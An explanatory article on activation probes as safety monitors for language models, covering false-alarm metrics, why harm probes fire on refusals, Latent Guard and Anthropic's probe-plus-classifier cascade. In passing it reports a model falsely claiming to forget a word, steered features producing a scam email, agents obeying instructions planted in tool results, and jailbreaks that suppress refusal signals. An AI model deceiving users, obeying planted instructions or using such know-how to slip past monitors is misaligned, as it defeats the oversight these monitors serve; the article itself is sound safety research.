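# Activation probes for harmful, dishonest and biased content, and their false alarms

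## What an activation probe is and how its false alarms are counted

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and scores some property, such as how harmful the text is or how likely the model is to be lying. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, and researchers first used them to find out what information a neural network holds at each stage of its computation. AI companies now also use probes as monitors, which score requests or replies so that an operator can flag, block or review some of them.

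Any monitor misses some cases it should catch and raises alarms over some harmless ones. The number of false alarms counted varies by orders of magnitude depending on how rare the real cases are. It also depends on exactly what the alarm is for, which is vague in many published results.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers, using the token's own list and those of earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every possible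 next token, picks one, and repeats the process with the longer text.

In these models, a token's activation can reflect the tokens before it but not those after it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the entire text. The read position, which is the token at which a probe reads, therefore affects what information the probe can use. A probe that reads at the last token of a request can use information from the whole request but none from the reply.

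### The linear probe

The simplest probe, and still a common one, computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid, squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1: a total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of 3 becomes 0.95. In geometric terms w is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score grows as the activation lies further along it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from this formula to estimate, at every token, the probability that an exchange between a user and a model is harmful.

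The weights come from labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) collect texts labelled 1 (an attack) or 0 (harmless), run each through the language model once, and save the activations from a layer near the middle. They then adjust the probe until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The penalty is −log(score) for a text labelled 1 and −log(1 − score) for a text labelled 0, so a confident mistake gets a far larger penalty than a hesitant one. The language model itself does not change. The probe flags a new text if the score exceeds a threshold the developers picked beforehand.

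Training favours any direction that separates the two sets of examples, whether it tracks harm or something that merely accompanies harm in those examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried to limit this problem by using a simple word-counting classifier to find and discard training texts dominated by a few telltale words. This removes the crudest shortcuts but cannot remove ones that nobody has thought of.

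Researchers who want to know what a model represents have a good reason to keep the probe simple. Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that a powerful probe might succeed through its own learning capacity, in which case its success would reveal little about the model. An operator who only wants correct flags has less cause to worry about this. Kramár and colleagues accordingly add small neural networks to their probes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, and their probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the model it monitors.

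### From many scores to one verdict

A probe can score every token, so an exchange of 2,000 tokens yields 2,000 scores, but the operator needs one decision. The obvious rules use the last token's score, the mean of all scores, or the maximum. In McKenzie and colleagues' data, the last token's score consistently performed badly, and rules that weighed all the tokens performed best.

Averaging a probe's token scores can miss attacks, while taking the maximum can cause false alarms, and both problems are clearest in long texts. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks because a few harmful lines barely changed the average. One design based on maxima missed none of the attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts, since at least one token in a million will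 nearly always score high. A compromise is to average scores over a short sliding window before combining them. Cunningham and colleagues do this in training because otherwise a single token with an extremely high score could cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

### Cost and uses

A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the language model already computes to write its reply. A linear probe on 4,096 activations needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token. The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate language model that reads the text and judges whether it is safe. A guard model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, at roughly two per parameter, which is about two million times as many as the probe.

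Published comparisons agree that probes save a great deal of compute, though the amount depends on what they are compared with. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than guard models of similar accuracy, and Kramár and colleagues estimate more than 10,000 times less than versions of Google's Gemini. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a linear probe performed as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the model being guarded. Copying the activations out also takes a little time. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured no detectable delay for single requests to a model with seven billion parameters, and a 0.067% delay for batches of eight.

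The best-known use of probes is monitoring live exchanges, which Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI all do or have built systems to do. Often the probe is the first stage of a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. *Activation Monitoring*, an early workshop paper, found that probes' errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers, which is one argument for combining the two.

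Probes can also give early warning, because the activations at the end of a request exist before the first word of the reply. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) poses a harder version of the problem for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The task is to predict, from a series of steps that are harmless on their own, whether the agent is heading for an unethical one. Probes can also test safety training by showing whether it has changed the model's internal processing as well as its wording. Alfano and colleagues want to use probes during training to track harmful behaviour as it arises.

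The effect of a false alarm depends on how the probe is used. In a system that blocks replies, a false alarm interrupts a user who did nothing wrong. When the probe is the first stage of a cascade, it triggers one extra check. In a study of safety training, it inconveniences nobody but may lead the researcher to the wrong conclusion about the model.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

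Recall is the share of target cases that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is the rate that a person reviewing the flags sees.

If a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with a recall of 90% catches 90 of the harmful ones. The number of false alarms is the number of the other 999,900 exchanges that it also flags.

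| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

A false positive rate of 1% sounds respectable, and it means that more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong. To be right half the time, the monitor may flag only one harmless exchange in about 11,000. With p for the share of exchanges that are harmful, the general formula, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives it, is

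precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

When p is small, the harmless majority swamps the denominator.

One in 10,000 is a realistic rate for some of what companies look for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compares finding them to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the 0.05% in the table as a refusal rate on harmless queries, though for a full cascade and not for a probe alone.

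The true base rate is seldom known, and precision depends heavily on it. In a worked example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an attack, and 8.3% when one in 1,000 is.

False positive rates depend on which harmless cases the tester chose. Alfano and colleagues set a threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions from a deliberately difficult collection. It flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in a similar test set, but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A rate measured on difficult cases is therefore probably too high for everyday traffic, and measuring on everyday traffic gives little information about the difficult cases. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack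 and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

### What a high AUROC can hide

Recall and the false positive rate both change with the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen target case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves an equivalent definition that is more useful here, in which the AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of each target case in turn.

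An average like this can be high even when the probe is useless at the low false positive rates that matter. If a probe scores 5% of harmless exchanges above every harmful one and the other 95% below every harmful one, a random harmful exchange outscores a random harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But recall is zero at any false positive rate below 5%. Among the million exchanges above, an operator who worked down from the highest score would go through nearly 50,000 harmless exchanges before reaching the first harmful one.

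Real probes can come close to this. Gao used probes to predict whether an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool result it had just received. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, at a threshold Gao had fixed on separate data to keep false alarms within 5%. The test was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, and other probes in the same paper did much better at the same 5% limit. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues are a less extreme case, with an average AUROC above 0.91 and a recall of 43% at a 1% false positive rate.

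AUROC is still useful for comparing two probes when nobody yet knows where they will run, because it does not depend on how rare the target is. McDermott and colleagues show that a popular substitute, the area under the precision-recall curve, is not generally better for rare targets and can favour groups in which the target is more common. But AUROC does not measure what share of a probe's flags will be correct. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for medical image analysis, gives a simulated rare condition for which the AUROC is 0.95 and the average precision is 0.32. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In an exploratory run, Gao trained a probe to do well only at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while at a 10% budget its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms declined. A version for a 5% budget did worse than the original,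 so the method does not always help, but the first result shows that the probe with the highest AUROC may not be the best one to use.

Part of the gap in Gao's agent test arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, whereas the 5% limit on false alarms applied to whole cases of ten attempts each. If each reading of a harmless task carries an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, ten readings carry a risk of 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, and twenty carry 64%. Readings within one conversation are seldom independent, so the true risk for ten could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A false-alarm rate per token is close to meaningless for a probe that scores every token. Alfano and colleagues set their final thresholds by session, reasoning that one false flag is enough to interrupt a session.

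Showing that a probe has a low false positive rate takes many harmless test cases. Gao calculates that if the threshold is set at the highest score among n independent harmless cases, n must be at least 59 to give 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5%. The same formula, ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rate), gives 299 cases for a rate of 1% and about 5,990 for 0.05%. A few hundred harmless prompts can therefore reveal a bad probe, but they are too few to show that a probe's false positive rate is low enough for live traffic.

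### One refused request, three targets

All of these measures depend on agreement about which cases are harmless. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi router, and the chatbot declines and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. If a probe flags the exchange, whether that is a false alarm depends on the probe's target, which is what it is supposed to detect.

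| Target | Question | Right answer | The flag is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Is the user asking for something harmful? | Yes | correct |
| The reply | Does the model give harmful help? | No | a false alarm |
| The model's intent | Is the model trying to bring the harm about? | No | a false alarm |

Every row has the same probe, score and threshold. Only the label differs, and it changes how the monitor is judged.

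Cunningham and colleagues train the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a single label for the whole exchange. Alfano and colleagues object that such labels make it hard to tell whether a probe can distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply. They label each stretch of a conversation separately, set separate thresholds for requests and for the model's assistance, and count an alert on a harmless reply as a false positive even when the request before it was harmful. Both choices are defensible, because companies use the flags for different purposes. Flagging a request that the model refused helps a company find users who keep asking for attack tools, but a company that uses the flag to cut off replies would also cut off the refusal and any safe advice in it.

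A tester can easily miss the difference between a probe that detects harmful requests and one that detects harmful replies. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the probe has 90% recall on harmful requests and a false positive rate of 0.05%. Suppose the model refuses 90 of the 100 harmful requests and complies with 10. If the probe reacts to the request whatever the model does next, it flags 81 of the refusals and 9 of the harmful replies. Its precision is 15% for harmful requests but only 1.5% for harmful replies, since 9 of about 590 flags are right. When it is used to detect harmful replies, its false positive rate over all traffic rises only from 0.05% to 0.058%, because refused requests are a small part of the traffic. Among the refusals alone, the rate is 90%. A tester would find the fault only by collecting refusals and examining them separately.

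Intent is the hardest target to label, because a reader can inspect a request or a reply but cannot tell from the text what a model was trying to do. Gao requires researchers to name their target before the experiment and does not let them rename it afterwards to claim a stronger finding. If a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, that shows it detects harmful requests, but calling it a detector of harmful intent is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

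The same difficulty arises well beyond refusals, and two terms help to describe it. A concept is *present* when the text or the model's processing involves it. It is *endorsed* when the model asserts it, intends it or acts on it. In the router exchange, harm is present throughout, even in the refusal, which has to mention the break-in to decline it, but the model never endorses it. When a model recites a false sentence on request, the falsehood is present, but the model endorses it only if it puts the sentence forward as true. A stereotype is present but not endorsed in a reply that quotes it to criticise it. Anthropic's account of its own probes describes internal patterns along the lines of "this seems harmful" that arise before the model has formed a response. Such a pattern is evidence that harm is present, and one would expect to find it in a model that is about to refuse.

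## Why a probe can react to something the model is rejecting

A model that explains how to make soap but declines to explain how to make methamphetamine has to represent some difference between the two requests, and that difference must be somewhere in its activations when it declines. A probe for harm can therefore fire on a refusal without malfunctioning. For the same reason, probes for dishonesty and bias can fire when a model rejects a falsehood or a stereotype.

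### Features for deception, bias and dangerous content

Direct evidence for this account came from Anthropic in May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, and split them into millions of components, which they call features. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

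x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, c is a constant list of numbers, and each f is the strength of one feature on the current token:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

This is nearly the formula for a linear probe, except that negative totals become zero and there is no sigmoid. The training is quite different because it uses no labeled text. Training adjusts all the weights to make the sum match the activation closely, and adds a penalty that grows with the strengths f, so the network learns to use few features at a time. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so they missed a good deal of what the model computes.

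Researchers label a feature after finding it, by reading the texts on which it is strongest. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking, bias, scams and biological weapons, and most of the texts they print for these discuss the concept rather than put it into practice. The feature they label "treacherous turns" is strong on a complaint about online platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. The biological weapons feature is strong on an explanation of why such weapons are hard to detect. A feature for gender bias in professions responds to a writer wondering whether to call a dental hygienist "she". Their test of a label is whether the concept "is reliably present in the context" when the feature is active. As in the router example, a concept can be present in this sense without being endorsed.

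These features do affect behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues forced the scam email feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. When they forced the gender bias feature to five times its maximum, Claude completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" only with feminine pronouns, then explained that this was an example of how stereotypes influence people. The same feature contributed to both a stereotyped answer and a criticism of the stereotype. But these experiments pushed the features far beyond their natural range, so they do not show that an ordinary activation means the model is about to misbehave.

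The most telling example of a false alarm involves a request for instructions to make methamphetamine, which Claude refused. Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each feature pushed Claude towards "cannot" as the word after "I". The largest contributor was a general harm feature, which also responds to texts about credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The same signal that helped Claude refuse would have set off an alarm attached to that feature. This is a single prompt and the contributions are estimates, but it shows the mechanism operating in a commercial model.

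Templeton and colleagues warn against reading intent into such features, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. When they asked Claude plain questions about itself, such as how it was feeling, the active features included ones for ghosts, being trapped, and AI that escapes human control. They suggest the reason may be mundane, since a model could use a feature for dangerous AI when it explains that its developers trained it to be harmless.

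They also describe a case in which the model did say something false. When asked to forget a word, Claude claimed it had, although its design makes this impossible. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply, and when the researchers strengthened it, Claude gave the word and admitted that it could not forget. The texts that activate this feature most strongly are about people facing dilemmas, and the researchers say they might not have predicted its role here. So features labelled as deception may be active when nobody is lying, and falsehoods may involve features with other labels.

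### A worked example with two coordinates

A linear probe can combine topic and endorsement in any proportion, but training often gives it the wrong one. To see why, suppose an activation had only two coordinates. The first, topic, measures how much the text concerns something harmful. The second, endorsement, measures how far the model goes along with it. Harmless text is at (0, 0), a reply that complies with a harmful request is at (3, 1), and a refusal is at (3, 0). These numbers assume that topic affects the activations more than endorsement does.

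A simple way to build a probe is to subtract the average activation of the harmless examples from the average of the harmful ones and use the result as the weights. If the developers train on harmful compliance and ordinary harmless text, this mean-difference direction is (3, 1). The score is then 3 × topic + 1 × endorsement, which gives 10 for compliance and 0 for harmless text. A threshold of 5, halfway between them, classifies every training example correctly, but it also flags a refusal, which scores 9.

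The natural remedy, adding refusals to the training set with the label "harmless", can fail. If refusals make up half of the harmless examples, the average of that class moves to (1.5, 0) and the mean difference becomes (1.5, 1). Compliance now scores 5.5 and a refusal 4.5. The harmless class averages 2.25, so the halfway threshold is 3.875 and the probe still flags refusals.

| Probe | Weights | Compliance | Refusal | Harmless text | Threshold | Flags refusals? |
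|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, no refusals in training | (3, 1) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| Mean difference, half the harmless examples are refusals | (1.5, 1) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 3.875 | yes |
| Endorsement only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | no |

If refusals make up a share r of the harmless examples, the direction is (3(1 − r), 1), a refusal scores 9(1 − r), and the halfway threshold is (9(1 − r²) + 1)/2. A refusal therefore scores above the threshold until r reaches two thirds. A developer who added a modest number of refusals and kept the same method would still get false alarms, and might wrongly conclude that the activations contain no information about endorsement.

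Raising the threshold to 9.5 for the first probe or 5 for the second also works on these three points, because compliance always scores a little above refusal. Real activations vary from text to text, however, which makes a narrow gap unreliable. If each coordinate varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that a random compliance outscores a random refusal is 0.67 for the first probe, 0.78 for the second and 0.92 for the third, which weights only endorsement. The first two do worse because variation in topic obscures the small difference in endorsement. But the third probe ranks compliance above ordinary harmless text only 92% of the time, while the first almost always does. The best weights therefore depend on whether the harmless cases a monitor will meet are mostly refusals or mostly ordinary text such as recipes and homework.

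### Training labels and fitting method

If the training set contains no refusals, a probe that uses only topic, a probe that uses only endorsement and a probe that uses the mean difference all separate the examples perfectly, so the labels give no reason to prefer one over another. Adding refusals labeled "harmless" rules out the topic-only probe. Whether the probe then uses endorsement well depends on how the developers fit it.

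The mean difference depends only on the average of each class, so it does not reflect how much topic varies within the harmless class. Topic ranges from 0 to 3 there, which makes it a poor guide. Logistic regression instead fits its weights to individual examples, penalising confident mistakes. On the three points above, with no other constraint, it would gradually turn towards the endorsement-only direction, because that direction leaves the widest gap between the classes.

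In practice, developers penalize large weights in logistic regression so that the probe does not fit chance patterns in a small training set. A very strong penalty brings the logistic-regression direction back to the mean difference. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports this effect in real models. With the strongest penalty tested, the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.999, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

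The number and difficulty of the examples also mattered. At the last token of the request, Mishra and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.999 between the trained probe and the mean difference when they trained on 100 harmful requests that the model had refused and 100 harmless ones that it had answered. With a more varied collection, which included harmless requests that sound harmful, the cosine was 0.975 with 100 examples per class and 0.32 with 2,000. A better method of fitting the probe therefore changes little when the examples are few and easy. The result shows that real probes can differ greatly from the mean difference, but because the examples were all requests, it does not show that the same training would stop a probe from flagging refusals in a reply.

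Templeton and colleagues also had trouble with mean differences. They took the few examples they had used to find certain features, subtracted the mean activations of one group from those of the other, and looked at which texts scored highest along the resulting directions. They could not interpret any of the directions. They limit this conclusion to probes built from very few examples, where the subtraction picks up every accidental difference between the two groups.

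### A request comes before its reply

No choice of labels can help a probe that reads at the last token of a request, because the model has not yet written a reply that could endorse anything. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one occasion and comply with it on another. If it refuses nine times in ten, the activation at the end of the request and the probe's score are still the same all ten times. If the probe is meant to detect harmful replies, a threshold low enough to catch the one compliance also flags the nine refusals.

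At most, such a probe can estimate what the model is likely to do next. Some information about that must be available by the end of the prompt. Mishra and colleagues point out that the model chooses the first word of its reply from the last layer's activation at the final token before the reply, so the decision about that word must be readable there.

A probe can use the activations in a model's reply to detect whether the model endorses the content, but those activations still contain information about the topic. A refusal's activations depend on those of the request before it, and a refusal usually names what it is refusing. This is why the refusal and the compliance have the same topic value in the two-coordinate example.

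### One phrase can decide the verdict

Scoring an exchange by its highest token score is risky in long texts, and especially so for refusals. Suppose a refusal of 300 tokens mentions a pipe bomb once. One token scores 0.97 and the other 299 score 0.02 each, so the maximum is 0.97 while the mean is 0.023. Adding tokens can raise the maximum but never lower it, so once one token crosses the threshold, the exchange stays flagged even if the model says "I can't help with that" and adds a paragraph of safety advice.

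In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each for a different kind of harm, such as weapons or employment scams. They then used the probes to score individual words in 300 short prompts and in some of the model's replies. "Weapons", "attack" and "chemical" consistently scored high, as expected if the probes respond to topic, but some words unrelated to harm also scored high. At one layer, the weapons probe gave 0.94 to "the" and 0.88 to "terrorism", and "say", "top" and "stopped" were among the highest-scoring words for employment scams.

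The training probably explains part of this. Shah and colleagues had only ten harmful prompts for each kind of harm and ten harmless ones, and they trained on all the tokens of each. If every token takes the label of its prompt, even the word "the" in a harmful prompt counts as an example of harm. To judge a text for harm in general, they took the highest score from any of the 55 probes, so a stray word can cause a false alarm by scoring high on just one of them. These examples come from small probes that weren't meant for deployment, and a larger training set would presumably remove the oddest ones. But "weapons" would still score high in a refusal that mentions weapons, although smoothing the scores or labelling passages separately can reduce the effect.

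### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

If a model first recognises harm and then decides to refuse, the two might be separate in its activations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat models wrap each request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to show that the reply should begin. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last of these template tokens. At both positions, the model has processed the whole request. They were interested in the template tokens because removing them often made a model stop refusing harmful requests.

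Harm and refusal usually occur together, so Zhao and colleagues needed cases where only one was present. They sorted requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. They calculated the average activation for each of the first two groups, then checked which average the requests in the other two groups resembled.

| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last template token |
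|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | closer to harmful, refused requests | closer to harmless, accepted requests |
| Harmless but refused | closer to harmless, accepted requests | closer to harmful, refused requests |

At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, and a few tokens later they grouped by what the model was going to do. A probe at the first position will therefore react to a harmful request even if the model is about to refuse it. A probe at the second position, trained on the two ordinary groups, will tend to flag requests the model refuses and pass harmful ones it answers, which is close to the opposite of what an operator looking for harmful replies wants.

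Zhao and colleagues consider another explanation for the template-token result, that the model may simply have misjudged the odd requests. To test this, they used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Their harmfulness direction was the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activation at the end of the request, and they derived a refusal direction from the template token. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was only about 0.1. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so they could not distinguish the two by refusals alone.

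Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a question for which recognising harm and refusing lead to different answers. The prompt states what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No".

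The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because merely pushing the model towards refusing would have favoured "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because that direction also changed the answer about the bomb to "No". It therefore seems to favour "No" whatever the request, which could hide a change in the model's assessment of the cake. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accept a narrow reading of the name "refusal direction", in which the direction mainly makes the model produce words of refusal. This may differ from a decision to decline.

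The evidence from the four groups also has a flaw. For the analysis at the end of the request, Zhao and colleagues ran the model without the later template tokens to decide which requests it had accepted. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that removing the tokens mostly made the replies incoherent. For Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share the model actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%, and many of those requests had received nonsense. Mishra and colleagues also ran different tests on 15 models with the full template. In those tests, scores at the end of the request were largely independent of each model's decision, while scores at the last template token followed it. The separation by position therefore still looks sound.

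It is less clear whether different kinds of harm share one harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that this direction may vary from one kind of harm to another, whereas the refusal direction looks more similar across them. Shah and colleagues found that, in all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variance among their 55 probes. But all 55 probes used the same kind of harmless text for comparison, so the shared direction may partly reflect whatever distinguishes a request from that text.

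It is also unsettled whether the harmfulness signal survives a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal strong. *HARC* (2026) describes jailbreaks as suppressing both signals before the reply begins, and proposes a training method that ties the two directions together in both the prompt and the reply. If the harmfulness signal does survive, a probe could detect a harmful request even when the jailbreak gets the model to answer it.

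### How Latent Guard works

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor on that hope and called it Latent Guard. It has no trained weights beyond those of the model it monitors, and Mishra and colleagues, who rebuilt it, give the recipe in full:

1. Collect about 100 harmful requests that the model refuses and 100 harmless ones that it answers. A search for stock phrases of refusal in the replies determines which are which.
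2. Run each request through the model and save the activation at its last token in every layer.
3. In each layer, average the activations of the harmful requests and, separately, those of the harmless ones.
4. For a new request, calculate the cosine between its activation and each of the two averages, in every layer.
5. Subtract the harmless cosine from the harmful one, and average the result over all the layers.
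6. Flag the request if the average is zero or more.

In symbols, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the harmful and harmless averages in a layer,

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

Suppose a model had two layers, with cosines of 0.82 and 0.74 in the first and 0.70 and 0.73 in the second. The differences would be 0.08 and −0.03, which average 0.025, so Latent Guard would flag the request. The threshold of zero is the point where a request resembles both groups equally, and it is set without estimating how many false alarms will follow. If a request is flagged, the operator can cut off the model's reply. If it isn't, the model should answer, which in principle also corrects needless refusals.

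Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a guard model with eight billion parameters. When harmful requests to Qwen2 used persuasive arguments, Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8% correctly. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests. However, Mishra and colleagues later found that Latent Guard performs poorly on reworded requests.

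Latent Guard has both problems from the two-coordinate example. It compares averages, so it cannot discount a topic that varies within a class. In its training set, the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one, so the labels cannot separate harm from refusal, and the method has to rely on the read position to do so. Zhao and colleagues tried adding harmful requests that the model had answered, but safety-trained models answer few of the standard ones. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this step, refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful group in 14 of 15 models.

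Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard at two token positions on a harmless prompt asking for four synonyms of "happy" that the user "can murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama 3 8B answered the prompt, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm at the last token of the request but not at the last template token. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused, calling the talk of murder concerning, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the last template token.

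## Probes that screen live traffic at Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI

Latent Guard compares averages from about 200 requests, so the probes that AI companies build for real users may not make the same mistakes. Companies can train on far more examples and have a second model check the flags. Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI have each published a description of such a system and reported how often it raises an alarm.

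### How Anthropic's probe handles stray high scores

Anthropic's first system of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers (2025), guarded against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One language model classified the user's prompt, and another classified the reply without access to the prompt. The second classifier could therefore miss replies that were clearly harmful only in the context of the request. The system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single one that reads the reply together with the request, then added a linear probe that runs before it.

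The probe scores every token as the model generates the reply, and one flag can block the rest. A single mistaken high score could therefore cut off a harmless reply. The developers guard against this in two ways.

The first is smoothing. Let z_t = w · h_t + b be the probe's total at token t, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. The probe averages the totals of the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

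The smoothed score is σ(z̄_t), and Cunningham and colleagues set M to 16. Suppose fifteen consecutive tokens each have a total of −4 and the next has a total of 12. That last token would score above 0.999 on its own, but the average of all sixteen is −3, which gives a score of 0.05. If all sixteen tokens had a total of 3, the score would be 0.95. Smoothing should therefore prevent a false alarm when a refusal names a weapon once. It would help much less if the refusal contained several sentences about why the weapon is dangerous and most of those tokens scored high.

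The sliding average applies during training. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, mixing each new total with the previous average, so it stores only one number between tokens.

The second safeguard is in the training penalty. An ordinary probe pays the same attention to every token in an exchange. Cunningham and colleagues weight each position by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

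loss = Σ w_t × penalty_t, where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

The penalty is the same as for an ordinary probe. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

A harmless exchange might have 100 positions, 99 with a smoothed total of −4 and one with a smoothed total of 3. Equal weights give the high-scoring position 1% of the weight, and the loss for the exchange is 0.05. The new weights raise that position's share to 92% and the loss to 2.8, so training concentrates on the position that would have caused the false alarm.

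The same weights solve a different problem in harmful exchanges. Each label covers a whole exchange, so an innocent opening is labeled "harmful" if the conversation later turns bad and "harmless" if it does not. With equal weights, the probe would learn to score such openings near 0.5. With the new weights, a low-scoring opening adds almost no penalty in training, so the probe can score it as harmless and give high scores only once harmful content appears.

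The researchers tested the two changes by setting each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and counting the attacks it missed. The probe with neither change missed the most attacks, each change reduced the number missed, and the probe with both missed the fewest.

### A first flag that triggers a second check

Cunningham and colleagues had already found in their 2025 work on reusing a model's representations that probes make an effective first stage. The newer tests suggest why a probe is good enough for that job but not enough on its own. On about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic had recruited to attack the system, the probe missed fewer attacks than a small language model trained for the task and nearly as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, as one would expect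 from a probe that relies partly on topic.

In the production system, a probe score above the first threshold therefore doesn't refuse anything. It sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier, and the system combines the two results:

final total = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total

Suppose the final threshold is zero and the classifier rates an exchange as probably harmless, with a total of −4. If the probe's total is 2, the final total is −0.7 and the reply continues. If the probe's total is 6, the final total is 1.5 and the system refuses. The classifier can therefore correct a mild false alarm from the probe, but a strong one can still cause a refusal.

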